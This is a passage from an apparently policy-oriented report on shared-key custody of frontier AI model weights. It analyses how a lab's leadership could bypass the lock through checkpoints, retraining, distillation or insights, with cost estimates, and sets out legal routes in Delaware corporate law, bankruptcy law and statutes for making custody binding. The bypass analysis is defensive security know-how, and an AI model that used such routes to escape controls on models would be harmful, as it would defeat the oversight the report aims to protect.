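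The lab will also have variants of the finished model, such as a compressed version or one tuned for a particular customer, and these may keep most of its ability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that techniques applied after the main training can greatly improve a model, typically at low cost. A chief executive could therefore use this year's techniques to improve last year's model.

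If the keyholders control only the newest model, their refusal withholds roughly one generation's improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and found that the best models advanced in a year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. That difference may be large for some dangerous abilities and trivial for others.

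The lock therefore has to cover the model's checkpoints and variants too. The lab could give each one the same protection as the finished model until three keyholders agree to relax it. A record of which models derive from which would let the auditor check for any left unprotected.

### What it costs to train the model again

If the whole family is under lock, the chief executive could order a new training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's costs and computing. As of July 2026, the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing, so $1 billion is a reasonable figure for the example lab.

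Repeating a training run costs much less than developing the model did, because the chief executive already has the results of the earlier research and employs the people who did it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went to experiments and other research. At those proportions, a $1 billion final run would come with $9 billion of other computing. Figures from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern.

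The cost of a rerun also falls over time, because better methods and data reduce the computing that a given level of ability requires. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens. Ho and colleagues start from the equation

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is the computing that went into training it, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes in Meta's Llama families, since the models in each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of

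e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Following the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models gives about 9.

An older estimate of about 3 comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the factor is now much higher for somebody who only wants to match an existing model. Its analysis includes improvements made after the main training, which the older estimate largely leaves out. For models from 2023 to 2025, it found a factor of 16 or about 60, depending on how it averaged results across levels of ability. A leader who rebuilds a refused model is catching up in this sense, because the company has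 already shown that the model is possible.

The higher figures are uncertain. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic noted that the detailed results included factors from about 1 to 19,000. The critic also blamed two models that used unusually large amounts of computing. When the author removed both, the higher average fell to 44 and the lower one stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other problems remain. Newer models may do well partly because their developers tuned them to the tests, and some models save on training by computing more each time they answer.

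The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, though its author says jokingly that his answer could change from day to day.

The table applies these estimates to the example lab's $1 billion run. It assumes steady progress and a lab that benefits from all of it.

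| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | Rerun after six months | Rerun after a year | Length of the later run on the same computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Models from 2012 to 2023 | $577 million | $333 million | 30 days |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | $408 million | $167 million | 15 days |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | $316 million | $100 million | 9 days |
| 20 times | MIRI, author's expectation | $224 million | $50 million | 4.5 days |
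| 60 times | MIRI, higher average | $129 million | $17 million | 1.5 days |

The new model would have different weights from the refused one, but that won't matter to a leader who wants the refused model's abilities. The replacement might even be better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5.

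Cost would hardly stop the leader of a large lab. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, so a $1 billion rerun would take 2 percent of that budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, $1 billion is about nine days' spending and $17 million is less than four hours'. Spending $17 million could pass as another experiment, though a board would probably ask about $1 billion.

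### Time and witnesses

A rerun started the day after the refusal would occupy the same computers for another 90 days, plus time for fine-tuning and testing. Doubling the number of processors might cut the run to about 45 days, but the lab would have to take the extra ones from its customers or its next model. Waiting a year would shorten the run, but the leader would get the model later overall.

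Many employees would also have to take part. Suppose a full-size run needs 60 people to prepare data, write code, keep the machines working and test the result, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of realising what the run is for and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 percent. It falls to 18 percent if a cheaper run needs only ten people, and to 6 percent if three people supervise AI agents that do the rest.

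These numbers are illustrative, and even 2 percent may be too high. A second run looks much like ordinary work on the next model, so most employees would have no reason to suspect anything. The lab could make a report more likely by telling staff when the keyholders have refused a request and which abilities the refusal concerned.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. It suits a leader who can already use the locked model in place, because using it produces the training data.

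Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the ability of BERT, an older language model, with 40 percent fewer weights. Training it took 3 percent of the computing used for BERT. At the same ratio, copying the example lab's model would cost about $30 million. But BERT was tiny by today's standards, and a frontier model's harder skills may not carry over as well.

Collecting the outputs is cheap. If the new model needs 10 billion tokens of them, they would cost $50,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens. They would take up about 40 gigabytes, or 2 percent of the size of the weights. If the lab limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, the weights would take 23 days to leave, but these outputs would take only 11 hours. The lab can't block them completely, because the service exists to send outputs.

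Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models did about as well as leading American ones on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing and budget. They list distillation among the techniques that helped. DeepSeek reported that the computing for V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, but analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million in total on hardware. Only an organisation that already had many computers and skilled engineers could therefore have done the final run at that price.

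In 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax of copying its models through their outputs, and Google has raised similar concerns. These complaints suggest competitors find the outputs worth collecting, but they don't measure how much ability the copies keep. A good way to measure this would be to train the same model with and without the outputs, then compare the two versions on tasks the developers had not prepared for, because scores on well-known tests could overstate the copy's ability.

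The price of a distilled model also understates the resources behind it, because the model benefits from computing that went into other models. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. This dependence helps custodians because distilling a model requires enough of its outputs, so controls on use also limit copying. These controls matter most for the version without safeguards, since safeguards block some of the most dangerous outputs.

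The keyholders could require the serving program to report to the auditor how much output each internal project collects. A project that gathered billions of tokens might stand out, but labs also generate large amounts of synthetic data for legitimate training, so the auditor would have to ask what each large collection was for. The lab could also extend the lock to any model trained mainly on the locked model's outputs by treating it as a variant of that model.

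### Why a thief has fewer alternatives

A thief who fails to get the weights is in a much weaker position than a leader whose request the keyholders have refused. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen weights, which work immediately, with algorithmic insights (techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper). An insight can improve many generations of models, so it may be worth more than any single model, but using it takes computers, data and skilled engineers. A thief without them could sell the insight to someone better equipped.

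Shared custody can't protect insights the way it protects weights. A lab can encrypt a document and split the key, but the researchers who wrote it still remember what it contains. The RAND team consulted 20 experts, who observed that some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The team identified 44 ways insights could leak, many of which don't involve hacking.

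The main defence is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. The fourth of the team's five security levels requires two people or a team to access the most sensitive insights. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A spy would then have to recruit several people to learn a complete training method.

None of this hinders a chief executive, who can give orders to every compartment. It might even help the executive, because researchers who see only their own work are less likely to notice that several ordinary tasks add up to a secret training run. A lab that divides its research this way should let the auditor see at least enough of every compartment to know which large runs are under way and why.

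| Way round the lock | Chief executive | Outside thief |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model in place | Can do so as an authorised user | Must use the public service or hijack an account |
| Use an earlier checkpoint or variant | Has it already, unless the lock covers it | Must steal it, but can then use it at once |
| Train the model again | Has the means, but needs time and the staff's cooperation | Needs a comparable lab, or a state behind them |
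| Distil it | Can collect outputs internally | Must collect outputs from outside, and may lose access |
| Use the insights | Already has them | Can carry them away, but needs the means to apply them |

A rival company or a major state already has computers and engineers, so it is closer to the chief executive's position than an ordinary thief is, but it still has to work out or steal the details that the lab's staff know.

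### What the delay is worth

Shared custody does not delay a leader who can use the model where it is already running, and only slightly delays one who has an unlocked checkpoint from the last days of training. If the lock covers both the running model and late checkpoints, the leader has to distil or retrain. This could take months at first, but the final training run could shrink to days within a year if the faster estimates of progress are right.

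Even a few months may matter if other developers are close behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* forecasts that new frontier abilities will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A leader who needs six months to rebuild a model might have it to themselves for only a few months. The same trend makes the lock less useful against thieves, who may soon be able to download something similar.

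This argument fails if one lab moves far ahead. Forethought expects that a leading project could gain a huge advantage once AI surpasses human experts at AI research. If custodians refused such a lab access to a model, it might rebuild the model six months later and still have no close rival. The lab's custody arrangements would need to cover the means of making a new model as well as its existing models.

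### Custody over training runs and computers

Forethought suggests that research projects using a lot of computing power could require approval from more people and a more thorough review. It also argues that no small group of executives should have much more computing power for AI research than anyone else. The example lab could adopt both ideas by requiring three keyholders to approve any training run above a certain size.

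Such a rule might also slow the development of new dangerous abilities. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers report that the largest past advances in AI methods took a lot of computing power to develop and test. Their evidence is a review of earlier work and some small experiments. If the finding holds for future advances, a leader couldn't make the most important ones secretly on a few machines.

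The size limit would have to fall as training became more efficient. Suppose the keyholders must approve any run that uses at least a tenth of the computing in the original $1 billion run. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a rerun would drop below the limit after about 25 months. That would take 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold each year, 12 months if tenfold, and seven months if sixtyfold.

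A lower limit would catch more reruns but give keyholders more to review. A lab that spent $5 billion a year on research computing could start at most 50 runs costing $100 million each, or about one a week. With a limit of $10 million, up to 500 runs a year could need review, or about ten a week. Keyholders with expert staff could probably review that many, though researchers would often have to wait. The rule should count all the computing that goes into one model, including the training of any model it started from, so that a series of small jobs gets the same review as one large run.

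Controls on training are harder to enforce than controls on stored weights. A locked file is useless without its key, but training a new model from scratch doesn't require anything the keyholders hold. The lab normally owns the program that assigns processors to jobs, so its chief executive can order staff to change it.

If the lab rents its computers, their owner could enforce the limit by refusing to assign more than a set number of processors to one project until it received three keyholders' signatures. But the owner may be a competitor. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which has its own frontier AI lab, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A competitor could learn when its customer planned to train a new model, and might gain from delaying the training. The lab could reduce this risk by having the keyholders send the owner only an approval and a number of processors.

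If the lab owns its data centres, the auditor could instead measure their electricity use and compare it with the list of approved runs. This could reveal a large undeclared run but couldn't stop it. It also wouldn't show whether a declared run had the purpose stated in the request. To check the purpose, the auditor would need to see the training code and data and test the finished model.

With these controls, three refusals could stop the lab from training any new large model. This is far more power than a veto over one file, and a keyholder with a commercial motive could do much more harm with it. The lab could limit that power by approving a yearly training plan and asking the keyholders to decide only on large runs outside it. They would also review any run, planned or not, that seemed likely to reproduce a model they had refused to release.

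## Whether custody binds a company's own leadership in law

Suppose the chief executive of the example lab orders two engineers to copy the weights from a server's memory without asking the keyholders. Whether a court could stop them depends on which document created the custody rule, who can change it, and who can sue over it. The strongest arrangement under present law is probably a rule in the lab's charter, backed by contracts that let outside keyholders go to court. Even then, a judge would need hours to respond and the copying might take minutes, so the law would help mainly by giving the engineers a good reason to refuse.

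The example lab is assumed to be a Delaware corporation, as Anthropic is. Other states and countries have different rules.

### Who could go to court

The lab itself has the most obvious claim, because its officers owe it a duty of loyalty, but the chief executive normally directs the lab's lawyers. The board could suspend the chief executive and hire its own lawyers, which may be the quickest remedy if enough directors are willing.

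A stockholder can sue on the company's behalf, but must usually first ask the board to act or show that asking would be pointless. Litigating that requirement alone can take months. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* also lets a majority of stockholders remove directors, though the new directors would still have to deal with the chief executive.

Outside keyholders can sue to enforce the custody rule only if a contract with the lab, or some other document, gives them an enforceable right. Holding a share of the key is not enough. An engineer who refuses an order to break the rule may be protected as a whistleblower, but that protection covers the engineer's job and doesn't let the engineer enforce the rule.

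In an emergency, a Delaware judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, but the lab's weights would take about 27 minutes to copy over a fast connection. A lawsuit could therefore prevent the copying only if somebody learned of the plan beforehand, or if the locks and limits on outgoing data delayed the copying long enough for a judge to act.

### Eight places to write the rule

| Legal form | Who can change it | Who could sue over a breach |
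|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Management or the board | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Board resolution | The board, by a later vote | The company, or stockholders on its behalf |
| Charter provision | The board and the stockholders together | The company and its stockholders |
| Contract with outside keyholders | All the parties to it | Any party |
| Escrow agreement | The lab, the agent and the beneficiary | Any of the three |
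| Trust | Whoever the trust agreement names | The trustees, and anyone allowed to hold them to their duties |
| Licence condition | The licensor and the lab | The licensor |
| Statute | The legislature | Usually a regulator or attorney general |

Internal policies are the easiest to change. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Under the February 2026 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need the trustees' consent. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public might learn of a weaker rule only on the day it starts to apply.

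A board resolution is a little stronger, because the chief executive can't repeal it alone. But under Delaware's default rules, a majority of directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors could meet and three of them could repeal the custody rule. The lab also can't turn its five keyholders into an ordinary board committee, since only directors can sit on one.

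A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document it files with the state. Changing it normally takes a board resolution and the votes of a majority of outstanding stock. The charter can require a larger majority, or the consent of a particular class of stock. These requirements are a serious obstacle for a chief executive who owns few shares, but a much smaller one for a founder who controls most of the votes.

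A contract with the outside keyholders prevents either side from changing the terms alone, but the lab could deliberately break it and pay whatever a court ordered. Similarly, a university that owned part of the lab's technology could license it on condition that the lab kept its custody rules, and only the university could relax that condition. But a lab usually creates and owns its weights, so outsiders may have nothing to license.

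Only a statute binds the lab whether or not its leaders and owners agree. They can lobby to change it, but they can't repeal it by their own vote.

### How far directors can hand over a veto

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires the board to manage a corporation's business or direct its management, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. If the directors promise by contract that three outsiders must approve every use of the company's main product, they may have given up part of the role that the law assigns to them.

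The leading modern case concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In April 2014, one day before its shares began trading, the company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his written consent before taking 18 kinds of action. These covered almost everything a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023.

J. Travis Laster (2024), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, held most of the challenged terms invalid in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. Under the two-step test he applied, a court first asks whether a contract sets up internal governance, meaning that it divides control of the company among its directors, officers and stockholders. An ordinary commercial contract passes at this step, even if it restricts what the board can do. If the contract does concern governance,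 the court then asks whether it substantially prevents directors from using their own judgment on management matters.

The bank argued that this distinction was impossible to draw, because every contract limits a board. A company that agrees to buy from one supplier can't buy from another, and a lender may forbid dividends until the borrower repays the loan. The Chancery court had taken a similar view in an earlier case, *Sample*. It upheld a company's promise not to issue new shares for five years without an investor's consent, reasoning that a board uses its authority when it signs a contract. Laster replied that courts can tell typical cases apart even if borderline cases are unclear. He listed seven factors that help, none of them decisive. The right-hand column applies each factor to a contract between the example lab and its outside auditor.

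| Factor | Sign of a governance contract | The lab's custody contract |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in corporate law | A section of the corporation statute provides for it | Looks commercial |
| The other party | A director, officer or stockholder | Looks commercial, because the auditor is a service provider |
| Subject | Sets terms on which insiders may act for the company | Looks like governance |
| Exchange | No evident commercial deal | Mixed, because the lab pays for a service but the service is a veto |
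| Purpose | Control is the point of the contract | Looks like governance |
| Usual remedy | A court order | Looks like governance |
| Duration | Long, and hard for the company to end | Looks like governance |

The features that make custody effective also make the contract look like governance. A court would more readily treat the contract as commercial if the lab could end it at a month's notice, or ignore it and pay damages, but such a contract would hardly restrain the chief executive.

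At the second step, the lab could argue that its keyholders control one file and not the whole company. Laster did not decide whether a shorter list of consent rights than Ken Moelis's would be valid. But he also noted that a restriction in a single area can be enough to break the rule, and a lab whose only product is its model may have little business outside the restricted area. A veto over copying the weights would be easier to defend than one that also covered running the model and starting new training runs. But it is the broader veto that restrains a leader, so the lab has a reason to look for a stronger legal basis.

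An insurer that agreed to cover losses from theft of the weights might insist on outside approval for copying them, much as a lender insists on limits to protect its loan. The restriction would then protect a real commercial deal. Its scope would probably match the insurer's interests, though, which concern theft more than a chief executive's private use of the model.

The company could also invoke section 141(a) against the keyholders. Laster observed that companies use it defensively, to escape restrictions on their boards. If the auditor sued to stop an unauthorized copy, the lab's lawyers might argue that the custody contract was never valid.

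### Section 122(18) and the appeal

Laster's ruling alarmed companies with similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which the governor signed on 17 July 2024, added section 122(18) to the corporation statute. The new section in the Delaware Code allows a company to make contracts with current or prospective stockholders, despite section 141(a), in which it agrees to:

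- refrain from specified actions
- obtain the consent of specified persons or bodies before it acts
- ensure that it, or others, will or won't do specified things

The company must receive something in return, but its board decides how much is enough. A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would have been unlawful if written into the charter. A company that breaks such a contract faces the remedies available under its governing law.

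The section requires the other party to be a stockholder or prospective stockholder, acting in that capacity, but it doesn't clearly require the same of the people whose consent the company needs. It says these people "may" include directors and stockholders, which suggests that others could be included too. The lab could therefore give the trustee one share and promise the trustee not to unlock the weights without the consent of three of the five keyholders. No court appears to have tested such an arrangement, and the directors would still owe the company their usual duties when they signed it.

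An older section of the Delaware Code, *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2023), goes further in one respect by covering agreements that limit a board's powers, including agreements with someone who owns no stock. But it applies only to close corporations, a legal form for companies with few owners, and stockholders with most of the votes must agree. A frontier lab with many employee stockholders would struggle to qualify.

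On 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without deciding whether he was right about section 141(a). Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the result depended on the difference between void and voidable acts. A void act has no legal effect, and nobody can repair it. A voidable act is one the company had the power to do but authorized in the wrong way. The company can later ratify it, and an opponent who waits too long can lose the right to object.

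According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* treats an agreement as voidable, rather than void, if the company could have reached the same result by any lawful route. The founder, Ken Moelis, could have put his consent rights, or vetoes, in the charter, so the agreement was only voidable. He regained those rights because the pension fund had sued too late, nine years after the agreement became public and six years after the comparable legal deadline.

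The new section didn't affect that outcome because it didn't apply to cases already under way. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* calls the section retroactive except for completed or pending cases, while Hoggatt and her co-authors describe the amendments as not retroactive. This disagreement shouldn't matter to the example lab, since it would sign a new agreement.

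The appeal gives keyholders some protection as time passes. If a custody contract goes too far but the lab could have put the same terms in its charter, a stockholder who knows about the contract can't safely wait nine years to challenge it. Investors are hard to fault for not challenging a contract they never heard of, so the lab should publish its custody terms, though not the technical details. A challenge in the first few years would still be timely, and the courts are still working out the consequences of the appeal. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) describes a June 2026 decision, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*, that discusses the void-voidable distinction in more than 100 pages.

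### The golden share

The lab can avoid most of this uncertainty through its charter. Section 141(a) allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, so the charter could let the five keyholders make decisions about unlocking the weights.

Laster described a quicker route for companies whose charters already let the board create new kinds of stock. The board issues a single "golden share" with special voting rights. The document that sets out those rights legally becomes part of the charter, so the consent rights comply with section 141(a). The example lab could issue such a share to the trustee, with no dividend and no resale value so that the trustee has no stake in the lab's profits. The lab could not weaken the custody rule without the trustee's consent, and the trustee would have to refuse unless four of the five keyholders agreed.

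The same method can protect the independent director. A majority of stockholders can normally remove a director without cause, but if the charter lets one class of stock elect a director, only that class can remove that director without cause. A founder with most of the ordinary votes could not then dismiss a keyholder chosen by the holder of the golden share.

### Anthropic's trust

According to Anthropic's 2023 description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust also receives advance notice of some actions that could significantly change the company.

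Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to have the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But because the arrangement was experimental, Anthropic let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. The trust therefore protects the company's mission well against a chief executive with a minority of the votes, but not against nearly all the stockholders acting together.

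The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. If Anthropic's chief executive ordered an improper copy of a model, the trustees could try to replace directors, and the new board could then dismiss the chief executive. The trustees would first have to find out about the order, and the process might take days. No published rule lets them refuse individual requests for the weights. A key share would give them that power, and they could use it much faster than their power over the board.

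### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation after the company accepted conditions. They were involved because a nonprofit had controlled OpenAI, and they supervise charitable assets in their states.

Under those conditions, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to take precautions, including halting a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to give notice of significant changes to its governance.

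An attorney general is a useful enforcer because the official doesn't work for the company, doesn't need to own shares, and isn't suing over a private loss. The conditions are also harder to change than a policy, since two public offices are watching. But they concern governance and releases, so a chief executive who secretly ran an unreleased model inside the company might never trigger the committee's power to stop a release. The committee's independence is uncertain too, because nearly all the foundation's directors sat on the company's board at the time of the reorganisation. The power to stop a release may also be hard to use, since three of the four directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 lost their seats within days.

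### Court orders and money

A keyholder who sues could ask for an injunction, specific performance or damages. An injunction orders somebody to do something or to stop. Specific performance orders a party to carry out a contract, for example by sending a request through the keyholders. Damages compensate the claimant with money.

Damages are a poor remedy for breach of a custody agreement. The auditor can normally recover only its own loss, and if the chief executive bypasses the lock, the auditor may have lost nothing except some future fees. If those fees were $2 million, damages would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, and the lab's stockholders would bear that cost, not the chief executive. The contract could set a larger sum in advance, but courts refuse to enforce a sum that amounts to a penalty. Paying damages also doesn't retrieve a copy of the weights.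 In his list of factors, Laster noted more generally that a party facing only damages remains free to break the contract and pay.

To get an injunction, the keyholder has to show a good case on the contract and harm that money can't repair. Delaware courts often give weight to a clause in which the parties agree that a breach would cause such harm. The agreement should include this clause and the lab's consent to an urgent hearing.

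A court order against a company generally binds its chief executive and any employees who receive notice of the order and act together with the company. Anyone who knowingly disobeys can face fines or jail for contempt. An engineer who has seen the order can refuse the chief executive because of it, without relying on a personal view of company policy. A judge could also order the lab to preserve its logs, seal a server or hand a disk to a neutral expert. Such orders may still be valuable after someone has copied the weights, because they can limit how far the copy spreads. They do little to stop a person who has a readable file and is willing to defy the court.

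### Can a chief executive exceed authorization?

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access and obtain information. It also lets some victims sue. The law applies easily to a thief, but it is less clear how a chief executive could lack authorization, since the chief executive often decides who may use the company's computers.

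In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court narrowed the offence of exceeding authorized access to a computer. It held that a police sergeant who searched a licence plate database for money had not committed the offence, because he was entitled to use that database, even though his purpose was improper. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. So a rule that the chief executive may use the model "only for proper purposes" would probably not support a criminal case, though a rule that no officer may open the decrypted weights at all would have a better chance.

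Only somebody with power over the chief executive can limit the chief executive's authority to grant access to the weights. The lab's charter or board could withdraw every officer's authority to grant access outside the release policy, and a technical barrier could enforce the restriction. If the chief executive then ordered an engineer to bypass the barrier, a prosecutor could argue that neither had permission. The defence would reply that the engineer had a valid account and the chief executive's instruction, and might reasonably have believed the instruction was lawful. To weaken that argument, the lab should tell its staff in writing that no manager can authorize a bypass.

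Having the keyholders run key brokers on their own machines strengthens the legal position as well as the technical one. The legal case becomes much simpler because a chief executive who has someone hack the auditor's broker is breaking into another organisation's computer, and the lab's permission is irrelevant.

The same ambiguity could affect new safety laws. Legislation that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would require developers to report any "unauthorized exfiltration" of a covered model's weights, and any unauthorized and malicious change to them. A chief executive might claim that a secret copy was authorized and needed no report. A statute could close that gap by defining as unauthorized any access that bypasses the developer's published custody procedure, whoever ordered it.

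### Software escrow as a precedent

Businesses have long used escrow as a form of custody for software. A customer that depends on a program may worry that its developer will go bankrupt or stop maintaining it, so the developer deposits the source code with an escrow agent. All three parties sign an agreement that lists the events that allow the agent to release the code to the customer.

1. The agent checks the deposit, sometimes by building the program from it.
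2. If the customer believes a release event has occurred, it sends the agent a formal request.
3. The agent tells the developer, which typically has a short period to object.
4. If the developer doesn't object, the agent releases the code. If it does, an arbitrator or court decides.

A custody agreement can borrow the three-way contract, the tested deposit and the written dispute procedure from source-code escrow. But escrow is meant to ensure that a customer eventually gets a copy, while shared custody is meant to prevent anyone from getting one improperly. Escrow also leaves the developer free to use its own code, whereas the arrangement at the example lab has to restrain the developer too. And although silence can lead to release in escrow, the weights should stay locked if a keyholder doesn't answer.

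An escrow agent usually decides whether an event listed in the agreement has happened, so an outside company with no AI expertise can do the job. The lab could have an escrow agent hold the encrypted backup or a spare key share, and leave judgments about dangerous uses to the keyholders.

### Insolvency and sale

If the lab went bankrupt, its weights might be its most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. Under US law, a company in bankruptcy can ask the court to let it reject contracts that both sides are still performing, which would probably include the custody agreement. Clauses that cancel a contract merely because of bankruptcy are often unenforceable, so the keyholders could not rely on an automatic right to lock the weights and withdraw from the agreement.

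Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a software customer with a licence keep its rights to the software, including rights under a related escrow agreement, after a bankrupt developer rejects the contract. A keyholder isn't normally a licensee, so it may not get this protection. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court held that rejection counts as a breach of the contract and doesn't cancel rights already granted under it. A keyholder might argue that its right to refuse had already been granted, but the lab's creditors would answer that the lab had only made a promise about future conduct.

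The court might also order keyholders to hand over their shares. Bankruptcy law lets a court order anyone holding recorded information about a debtor's property to turn it over, and a key share could count as such information. An honest auditor would obey the order, but foreign keyholders might be harder to compel, so keyholders' locations matter in private disputes as well as when a state tries to seize a model.

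The effect of an ordinary sale depends on its form:

- If a buyer purchases the lab's stock, the lab remains bound by its contracts and charter, but the buyer now controls most of the votes.
- If the lab merges into another company, that company generally takes over its contracts. The golden share may disappear in the merger unless its terms clearly require consent to mergers too.
- If a buyer purchases only the weights, it generally takes on the custody agreement only if it agrees to.

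The agreement should forbid any transfer until the buyer has signed the same terms and the keyholders have tested the buyer's system. Encryption gives the practical protection, because a buyer who needs the keyholders to decrypt the weights has a strong reason to negotiate with them. A statute requiring custody of dangerous models would be safer still, because it could bind the buyer directly.

### What the statutes require

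None of the main laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to share control of its weights with outsiders.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, including on insider threats. A company could meet these duties with shared custody, or with its own staff and ordinary access controls.

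California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closer to addressing the insider problem. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", and it protects certain employees who report serious dangers. But the developer chooses the security measures, and the law doesn't require an outsider to approve anything. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is a thousandth of the cost of the example lab's model.

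New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on written safety frameworks and incident reports, not on outside control of keys.

The White House Accord of September 2026 adds outside scrutiny but no outside keyholders. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between the president and six companies, covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A keyholder can refuse before the weights are unlocked, whereas an auditor who finds a problem can report it afterwards. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it wouldn't help an auditor whom the chief executive ignored.

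Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would go further than these laws in some ways. Developers would have to maintain a security programme that can withstand insiders, test it regularly against insider attacks, and give a government agency detailed documents about it on request. An agency could also gain the power to block the deployment of unsafe models, though it might have to go through a court. The security section doesn't propose shared custody, but lawmakers could add it with a short requirement that no single person or group under common control be able to decrypt a covered model's weights. They would then have to define "control" in a way that stops a company from appointing keyholders who would simply obey its leadership.

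### Clauses for the example lab

The lab could divide its rules between the charter, which is hard to change, and a contract that the outside keyholders can enforce. Its lawyers might start from these terms:

1. **Acts covered (charter).** Nobody may copy, run, alter or delete a covered model except under the release policy or with the required number of keyholders. Checkpoints, variants and models trained mainly on its outputs are covered too.
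2. **Changes (charter).** Weakening this rule requires the golden share's consent as well as the usual votes. The same applies to a change made through a merger, a move to another state or a transfer to a subsidiary.
3. **No authority to bypass (charter and employment contracts).** No director, officer or manager can authorize access outside the procedure. An employee who refuses such an instruction keeps their job and pay.
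4. **Right to sue (contract).** The trustee, auditor and public body can each enforce the agreement alone. The trustee signs as a stockholder, to bring the contract within section 122(18).
5. **Warning (contract).** The lab's systems notify all five keyholders automatically of any attempted bypass, through a channel that the chief executive can't switch off.
6. **Urgent relief (contract).** The lab accepts that a bypass causes harm that money can't repair, agrees to an immediate hearing, and must suspend the disputed act until a judge has ruled.
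7. **Sale and insolvency (contract).** No transfer takes effect until the recipient accepts the agreement. If a court rejects it, the keyholders may ask that court to require equivalent protection from any buyer.
8. **Partial invalidity (contract).** If a court strikes down one veto, the others survive. The veto over copying sits in a separate clause from the vetoes over running and training, because it is the easiest to defend.

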